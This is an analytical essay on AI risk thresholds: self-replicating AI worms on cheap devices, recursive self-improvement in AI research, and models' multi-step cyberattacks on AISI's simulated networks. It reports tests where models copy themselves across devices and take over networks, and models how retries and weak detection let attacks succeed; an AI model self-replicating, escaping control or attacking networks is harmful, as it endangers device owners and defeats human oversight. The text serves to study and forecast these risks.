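Both experiments depended on GPUs, which are uncommon outside data centres. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI could spread through cheap household devices instead. It ran a small model, Gemma4-26B, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so a sentence of 20 tokens would take nearly a minute.

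Anthropic also tested copying across eight simulated Android devices, with the way into each one left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But it was far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2, so the small models could not yet spread by themselves.

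Anthropic projected that a model of about 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. It based this on past growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a limited guide to narrow abilities like this one. Palisade's 33% success rate for a model with 27 billion parameters does not show that small models already have the ability, because Palisade used a data-centre GPU and making one copy is much easier than making several in a row. If each copy had only one try at that rate, three copies in a row would succeed less than 4% of the time.

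Even a capable small model would be slow on such hardware. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the television boxes, setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B. *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, in Tom's Guide, quotes Anthropic's report as giving "a doubling time of days". Slow copying also reduces R, because a copy that needs 150 hours to produce a successor must survive more than six days to produce one.

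Tom's Hardware considered the threat impractical for now. It calculated that one agent, taking 28 hours per device, would need around 6,300 years to infect two million devices, which is about the peak size of a real network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf. But a self-copying program shares the work among its copies, and one copy needs only 21 doublings to reach two million. If every copy always has a target and never fails, that takes about 24 days at 28 hours per doubling, or 131 days at 150 hours. It would take longer if some copies failed or if each model needed several devices to run. Limited computing power is a stronger objection, since Anthropic itself estimated that the whole network would provide only about as much as 40 H100 data-centre GPUs.

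### What the critics dispute

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear eventually but disputes the description of these tests. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he calls the break-in trivial and says the result was "not full propagation". A worm normally puts a complete copy of itself on every machine, whereas Anthropic split models across devices. Bailey thinks a real AI network would more likely install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere.

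Mirai, a network of hijacked routers and cameras that caused major internet outages in 2016, already ran on many kinds of devices, but people had to do some work for each new type of chip, at least to recompile the program. AI could automate that work, though Bailey does not think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. "It's not going to do new stuff," he told Engadget. He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders instead.

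Ordinary programs have already passed the threshold of R = 1 on badly protected devices, as Kimwolf's two million infections show. AI matters most on machines that a fixed program cannot infect, because it increases the number of machines where an attempt can succeed. A small increase in R may then be decisive, but only where R is now just below 1. Bailey's account is compatible with a threshold, but one less dramatic than the arrival of a new kind of organism.

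Bailey also thinks the remedies are familiar, such as patches, good passwords and separation between networks. These reduce the factors in R. Separation cuts the number of machines a copy can try, patches and passwords cut its chance of success, and faster detection shortens its survival. The factors multiply, so halving all three would cut R from 4 to 0.5, an eightfold reduction. Anthropic's proposals work the same way. It suggests that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict their access, and it cites the British ban on easily guessed default passwords. But owners differ greatly in how well they protect their machines, and a worm can spread if enough of them are poorly protected.

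Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, mainly disputes the date. He would have predicted that people should start to worry seriously in the summer of 2027, but he told Engadget that Anthropic may know more about unpublished research than he does. If R rises gradually, this half-year difference matters less than it seems, because more than half a year may pass between R crossing the threshold and serious harm.

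### How much time a steady rise leaves

Suppose that R passes 1 on day 0 and keeps rising by an amount a each day, so that R = 1 + a · t after t days. With a generation time of T days, the number of copies grows at a rate of about (R − 1) / T per day, which equals a · t / T. Adding up this rate from day 0 to day t gives the logarithm of the total growth factor, M:

ln M = a · t² / (2T)

Solving for t gives the time it takes the number of copies to grow by a factor of M:

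t = √(2 · T · ln M / a)

If R rises by 0.1 a month, a is about 0.0033 per day. For a million-fold increase, ln M is 13.8. With a three-day generation time, the formula gives √(2 × 3 × 13.8 / 0.0033), or about 158 days. The table gives other cases:

| Generation time | Thousand-fold growth | Million-fold growth | R when growth reaches a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 112 days | 158 days | 1.53 |
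| 1 day | 64 days | 91 days | 1.30 |
| 1 hour | 13 days | 19 days | 1.06 |
| 14 seconds | 20 hours | 28 hours | 1.004 |

Because of the square root, copying 72 times faster shortens the time by a factor of only about 8.5. A program with a generation time of 14 seconds, which is how long a copy of Slammer took to find a new victim, would still need more than a day. Slammer was much faster because its author released it with R already in the hundreds, so defenders never saw a slow stage.

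The formula assumes that enough copies exist on day 0 that they do not all die out by chance, and that targets never run short. It also treats growth as continuous, which is accurate when R is near 1 but slightly overestimates the speed of growth when R is further above 1. If every copy produced its successors exactly three days after it started, the million-fold increase would take about 171 days.

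Much of this time passes before anyone is likely to notice. With a three-day generation time, the number of copies has grown a thousand-fold by day 112, 46 days before it reaches a million-fold. With a one-hour generation time, the same interval is only about five days. The agency in the earlier timetable needed 79 days from the appearance of a reliable sign to an effective countermeasure. It would stop the three-day program in time only if the sign appeared before the number of copies had grown about thirty-fold, and it would be too late for the one-hour program even if the sign appeared on day 0.

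Outbreaks also grow larger as R approaches 1 from below, but if a program copies itself slowly, this warning may come too late. At R = 0.99, an outbreak averages 100 copies but lasts roughly 100 generations, or 300 days if each generation takes three days. If R rises by 0.1 a month, it goes from 0.99 to 1 in three days. Slow copying therefore weakens the warning before the threshold, though it leaves more time to respond afterward.

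### When R jumps

A newly discovered flaw can raise R suddenly, because machines that used to resist the program become vulnerable. If R jumps to 2, the number of copies doubles in each generation, and a million-fold increase takes 20 generations. With a three-day generation time, that is 60 days, compared with 158 days under the steady rise. With a one-hour generation time, it is 20 hours instead of 19 days. A jump therefore takes away a larger share of the defenders' time when the program copies quickly.

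AI makes such jumps more likely to matter because it can turn a published description of a flaw into an attack without a person having to write it. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts by looking up published information during the attack. Owners of vulnerable machines sometimes take months to install a patch, as Slammer's victims did. The worm took days to spread, so defenders would still have some time, but less than they are used to having against human attackers.

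In 2025, the research organisation GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI gave many more people the ability to write elite attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports that, under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The survey was a pilot, and participants gave their opinions before Anthropic's Claude Mythos models came out, so it is better evidence that the risk would rise than of how much it would rise.

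A new model could also make R jump. In Palisade's tests, success rose about fivefold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out three months apart. If the other two factors stayed the same, a program with R = 0.3 under the older model would have R = 1.5 under the newer one. Opus cannot copy its own weights, but open-weight models also improve one release at a time, so R could rise in steps. The formula for a steady rise is accurate only if many small improvements by different people add up to a roughly straight line.

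### Would slow replicators come first?

According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic's report compares AI worms to coding agents in 2024 and describes the present results as "signs of life". Coding agents were clumsy then but improved quickly, so the comparison implies that faster replicators would follow slow ones. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* likewise reports that Anthropic expects such systems to replicate slowly at first. If so, defenders would have useful time to protect devices. This expectation is reasonable because slow hardware and large model sizes hold these programs back, and both limits usually ease gradually.

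The experiments so far make it less certain which kind of program will pass R = 1 first. Palisade's agents copied models between GPU servers in under an hour, months before Anthropic described copying that takes days on television boxes. Household devices are plentiful but slow, while GPU servers are fast but much rarer and usually better protected. The order depends on whether small models improve before stronger ones get better at finding weak servers. Anthropic's researchers say that the first replicators might be a "digital slime mold" or more powerful models able to break into data centres, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

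Bailey's small program that takes instructions from elsewhere could also skip the slow stage, because it would not have to install a model on every device. It might spread almost as fast as ordinary malware and use AI only for machines it did not recognise. Tom's Hardware describes a similar hybrid. Programs that carry a model everywhere copy themselves slowly, and an attacker has little reason to build one if a faster design is available.

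Someone would also have to recognize a slow replicator as an AI, rather than as another of the many infections on cheap devices. Its network traffic should make it easier to spot, since it has to send several gigabytes to each new host, but few owners of television boxes check their traffic. The developers who could test for self-replication have made it less central to their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

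Most of these tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. AISI's measure of the ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. For the next few years, an outbreak is probably more likely to start with a person releasing such a program on purpose than with a model copying itself unprompted. That person can wait for a better model or a new flaw to exploit, and doesn't need to release a slow version first.

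## AI systems that do AI research

Unlike a computer worm, which makes copies no better than itself, AI that helps develop AI can have a successor that does this work better than it did, and that successor can help build a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines smarter than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the return on reinvesting intelligence in itself as the key issue. Progress accelerates if each round of improvement makes possible a larger next round, but if each round leads to a smaller one, progress slows even if AI does all the research.

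### When software speeds up its own improvement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software on a fixed amount of computing power, it has this form:

growth of A per year = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the software, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much progress extra effort yields. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, constant effort adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth slows.

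Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of those chips, so research effort E is proportional to software efficiency A. The yearly percentage growth of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ > β and falls if λ < β. Researchers usually state the condition for accelerating growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β. In the long run, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

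With β = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is about 7% longer at r = 0.9 and about 13% less at r = 1.2. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into less than eight times the length of the first. The table measures time in lengths of the first doubling:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for a thousand-fold improvement | Time to infinity |
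|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 13.9 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.05 | 0.73 | 8.6 | 29 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

No software can improve without limit, so the last column shows the longest the model could hold. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency and so can improve only twofold. As software nears such limits, r falls, and a period of acceleration may turn out to be a "growth spurt".

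Software progress does not suddenly speed up when r passes one. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, software efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles every 230 days. After such a doubling, the next would take about 232 days at r = 0.99 and about 229 days at r = 1.01. Passing one changes whether successive doublings get longer or shorter, but as with Fermi's pile at k = 1, the effect is small at first and becomes large only later.

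### The work that people still do

While people still do part of the research, they limit how fast the whole can go. If a share f of the working time becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI did 26% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99% it would go 100 times as fast. There is no sharp threshold, but most of the gain comes as AI's share nears 100%. These figures are upper limits, because AI takes time too. If AI did 99% of the work ten times as fast as people, the speed-up would be about 9.

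Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into the limit it describes, because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and warns that a failure in any part of the process can constrain the whole.

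For the same reason, a large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in finished projects. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding used to take half of their time and the rest of their work is no faster, even instant coding could only double the number of projects they finish. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding lets engineers test more ideas without finding good ones much more often, so research speeds up by less than the rise in code. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

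According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Two readings cannot establish a curve, but if the share followed the S-shaped formula from the first section, it would reach 90% about five and a half months after August and 99% after nine and a half. The upper limit on the speed-up would rise from 1.35 to 100 in that time, after rising only from about 1 to 1.35 in the previous six months.

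However, the index is a weak guide to f. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads. If the index counts tasks and not hours, the slow tasks that remain may also take up more of the day than it suggests. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

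The index also contains no information about r. If AI did all the research and r were 0.9, progress would speed up greatly at first, but each later doubling would take longer than the last.

### Estimates of r

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion in software alone, because r may well be above one. Davidson and Houlden later built a model in which the outcome also depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start and how far software is from its limits. None of these quantities is easy to observe.

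Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from past growth. As long as software improves at a steady rate, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency triples each year, while AI companies' staff and chips also roughly triple, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Their central estimate is therefore exactly at the threshold, and the inputs are too uncertain to say on which side the true value lies. The studies they collected put yearly software progress anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10-fold at the frontier, partly because some count only the initial training of a model and others every stage. The table keeps effort growing threefold a year:

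| Software improvement per year | r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The last column extends the condition to research that AI only partly automates. Effort then rises less than proportionally with A, so r = 1 is no longer enough. Past data suggest that software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At r = 1, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for the loop to sustain an acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

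Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, and ln 4 / 16 is about 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high; a twofold gain would give about 4% per point. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

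That conclusion is reasonable but not very secure. If software improves tenfold a year, the requirement falls to 7%, which the two-year average of 9% already exceeds. That average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have been about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain is in fact rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

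Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the numbers of Cunningham and colleagues imply it would have to be less than twice as strong. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

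Computing power complicates all of these estimates. Better software may help only in larger training runs. If so, progress by automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall, whatever value of r past growth implied. Experiments need chips as well, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers might spend most of its time waiting for results. But better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can accelerate progress even when software alone would not, though they expect it to work more slowly.

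### A faster pace at Anthropic

METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR published this estimate, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

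Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. The 26% of work that Claude led in August could have raised it at most 1.35-fold, even if that work had become instantaneous. If faster research translates directly into faster growth in scores, most of the effect must come from work that people lead with Claude's help. This fits what staff told METR about research advancing mainly through assistance rather than autonomous contributions. A measure of autonomy alone would have missed much of the acceleration.

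Published estimates of the acceleration have risen quickly. In the system card released with Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more, and in the card for Haiku 5.5, at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore reflects better information as well as faster progress.

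METR gives an overall range of 1.3 to 3 and warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the comparison. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

The most dramatic number, and the least reliable, comes from informal polls in October, in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up by the same factor as its employees. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and for overlooking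 that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Naam's evidence points the other way. OpenAI recorded how often its models finished real research tasks without help, and they succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's figure was no better than the figure for the whole period. At an 86% success rate per task, a model would complete twenty tasks in a row only about 5% of the time.

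METR and Naam could both be right. They studied different companies, and METR's doubling concerns scores on well-defined tasks with easily checked answers. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow abilities could be enough to drive the loop if they include improving algorithms, and there might be little noticeable effect on the rest of the economy at first.

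Many forecasters nevertheless came to expect faster progress after METR's report. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano, whose essay made the case for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause.

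People inside the companies had already given warnings. In September, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on the pace of AI research. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Those extrapolations are about the share of work that AI can do, and they don't show whether progress would then speed up or slow down.

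### Which measure would show r nearing one

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates a reproduction number for improvements. The number is the gain in later research productivity from an improvement, after losses in the development process, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below one.

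In Burtsev's model, a system that has just crossed the threshold is hard to tell from one that is only speeding up, and a large budget can produce fast progress even below the threshold. A benchmark curve alone is therefore poor evidence that a system has crossed it. METR's 1.9 could come from a rising share of automated work with r below one. The acceleration would then fade once there was nothing left to automate.

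Even when r is above one, this shows up late in a benchmark curve. In the simple model with β = 1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the formula reaches infinity, so growth has doubled when half the time is gone. At r = 1.2, with a first doubling of 230 days, the formula reaches infinity after 4.9 years and growth doubles after about two and a half, which leaves a long time to respond. But if full automation had first made research ten times faster, the formula would reach infinity after 178 days and growth would double after 89, sooner than the 113 days it took for METR's review of Anthropic's July models to appear.

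Burtsev's model is somewhat reassuring here, because an improvement helps the next round of research only after developers have built it into a working successor. This delay, the generation time, limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow, however many researchers there are. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, the effect doubles at most once every 1.9 years. With a two-month cycle, it can double every 7.6 months. The generation time is therefore worth publishing, and outsiders can already observe part of it from release dates.

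The gain in research productivity per index point would give an earlier sign than the benchmark curve, because it could rise from 9% towards 15% before any self-sustaining acceleration began. But no company publishes it, and an estimate from staff surveys can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is more than the gap between 9% and the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues would especially like companies to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. An easier alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

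One company's figures might still be falsely reassuring, because laboratories learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be past the threshold when none is past it alone. If each of two similar laboratories passes on 0.7 of an improvement to its own next cycle and 0.4 to the other's, the combined reproduction number is 1.1.

In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's report. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. The same objection applies to some of the data that would show r approaching one, so the earliest warning may be visible only to the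 company and the few outsiders it gives access.

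## Multi-step cyberattacks that succeed only when every step works

Outsiders can follow AI's progress at cyberattacks more easily than its progress at AI research, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models itself and publishes many of the results. An attack on a company's network usually takes dozens of steps, so a model can improve at every step for a long time without completing an attack, and then, within a few months, begin to succeed.

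### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish, an average of about 38 minutes per step.

The network is an easy target because the attack starts after the intruder has got in, nobody defends the network, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded that a model that completes the attack can take over small, weakly defended networks, but left open whether it could take over well-defended ones.

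Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

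Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of 26% to 88%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported GPT-5.5's score as 2 of 10, but the gap between that and 3 of 10 is too small to mean much.

### Why completion comes late

Suppose that each step works with probability p, whatever happened at the steps before it. The chance of getting past step k is then p^k, so the chance of completing all 32 steps is p^32. Adding up the chances of getting past each step gives the average number of steps before the first failure:

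p + p² + … + p^32 = p · (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

| Chance that a step works (p) | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

As p, the chance of success at each step, rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of steps completed grows less than fourfold, while the chance of completing the whole attack grows about 240-fold. Someone who ran ten attempts at each of these two values of p and recorded only completed attacks would probably see none at 0.80 and one or two at 0.95.

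The transition takes longer than the table may suggest. For the chance of completing the attack to rise from 10% to 90%, the failure rate per step has to fall from 6.9% to 0.33%, a 21-fold improvement. If failures halved every four months, this would take nearly 18 months. A 64-step attack would need failure rates about half as high at both ends but the same 21-fold improvement, so in this model extra steps delay the transition without making it faster.

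### Where equal steps fail to fit

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a 95.3% chance of success at each step and a 22% chance of completing the attack. Ten attempts should then have produced about two completions, with about a 9% chance of none. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to a 97.6% chance at each step and a 46% chance of completion, compared with the 30% that AISI measured. Luck could explain either gap, but both models completed the attack less often than predicted.

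Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed three attacks, so its seven failed attempts must have reached about step 18 on average. If every step were equally hard, they would have reached only about step 13. Failures that come late and close together suggest that a few steps are much harder than the rest. For example, if 31 of the steps worked 99% of the time and step 21 worked only 41% of the time, a model would average 22 steps and finish 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did. Many other arrangements would also match both measurements.

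The completion rate can also rise more abruptly when a chain has one hard step. If a new version raised the success rate on step 21 from 41% to 90% and improved nothing else, the completion rate would rise from 30% to 66%.

Results for other models also suggest that some steps are harder than others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped gaining from extra computing power at a low level, apparently because it lacked an ability it needed.

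When a model stalls partway through an attack, the next step is not necessarily hard. AISI cautions that its step counts don't show whether a model lacked the skill for a step or lost track of a long plan. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI testing company Irregular, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. If models fail this way, the steps are not independent, because an error at step 5 can lower the chance of success at step 15.

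### Repeated attempts

The chance of at least one success in N independent tries, each with probability q, is

1 − (1 − q)^N

An attack that works 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. The 32-step attack has a 0.1% chance of success if each step works 81% of the time, but it needs steps that work 98% of the time to have an even chance in a single try. An attacker who can make 1,000 tries therefore reaches an even chance of success much earlier than one who gets a single try.

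The price of an attempt depends heavily on the model. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. A thousand runs would therefore cost about $85,000 with Opus 4.6 and $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not even get as far as Sonnet 4.5. If a model lacks a skill that the attack requires, q is zero and more attempts won't help.

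Several small runs are also not equivalent to one large run with the same total budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all have failed where one run of 100 million might have succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that splitting a budget across parallel attempts helped less on software and mathematics tasks where a model works in a persistent environment than it did on question-and-answer tests. They did not test this on the cyber tasks.

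A large budget matters so much partly because a model can retry a step within the same run. Suppose each try at a step works 30% of the time. With five tries per step, the model passes a step 83% of the time and completes the attack 0.3% of the time. With ten tries per step it completes the attack 40% of the time, and with twenty, 97%. The model's skill is the same in all three cases, so cheaper tokens could push an attack past its threshold without a better model.

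This calculation depends on the absence of defenders. Suppose instead that each failed try has a chance d of alerting someone who ends the attack, and that the model may otherwise keep trying. If s is the chance that a try works, the model passes a step with probability

s / (s + d · (1 − s))

If each try at a step succeeds 30% of the time and defenders detect 1% of failed tries, the model completes all 32 steps 48% of the time. This falls to 3% if defenders detect 5% of failed tries, and to 0.1% if they detect 10%. A defender who misses nine out of ten failed tries can therefore still stop almost every attack of this length, if one alert is enough to end it. Tests without defenders don't measure this effect.

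Because attackers can retry, even a low success rate matters, and a low rate is hard to rule out by testing. At 95% confidence, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, which would cost around $250,000 at $85 per run.

### The dispute over all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that smaller language models lacked and that appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came largely from the scoring, because many tests accept only an exactly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%.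 The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the jumps became smooth, predictable curves when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures such as the probability of each token.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the improvement was still sudden.

Other critics questioned the smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a score for multiple-choice questions should reflect whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. The Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities (lower is better), can improve without this ability. The paper gives the example of two models that ignore the question but score 1.5 and 0.75. On a test where each of four options is correct equally often, a model scores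 1.5 if it is always certain of the same option and 0.75 if it gives every option 25%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, objects that sharp changes remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation, so the choice of measure cannot explain all of them.

The dispute is about how to describe a model's ability, and Schaeffer's argument is a good reason to forecast with a smoother measure than completed attacks. But an attacker who needs control of the whole network gains nothing from completing 31 of 32 steps, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure the result. Skill can grow smoothly while completed attacks rise suddenly, because if each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^32.

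Real attacks fall somewhere between needing every step to work and gaining something from each step. An intruder who gets halfway may already be able to steal files, and a network often has more than one route to the same target. With two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 19% of the time. Harm can therefore begin before a model can reliably complete one long chain of steps.

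### How much warning partial progress gives

Counting steps gave some warning of the first complete attack. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through The Last Ones about two months before Mythos Preview finished it. Based on its average, the formula would have predicted that about one attempt in five would already succeed. That estimate was too high, but it erred on the safe side, like the early forecasts for Fermi's pile. Still, two months is less than the 79 days the agency in the invented timetable needed to put a countermeasure into effect.

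The number of steps a model completes also depends on its token budget, and a small budget can understate both the model's ability and how fast ability is rising. AISI measures ability on single cyber tasks by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

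Tests of single skills give even less warning when a model's success rate is already close to 100%. According to AISI, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set every time with the small budget. But a model could easily get a perfect score on a few dozen attempts at single tasks whether its steps work 98.4% or 99.9% of the time. At 98.4%, it would complete 32 steps in a row only 60% of the time, compared with 97% of the time at 99.9%.

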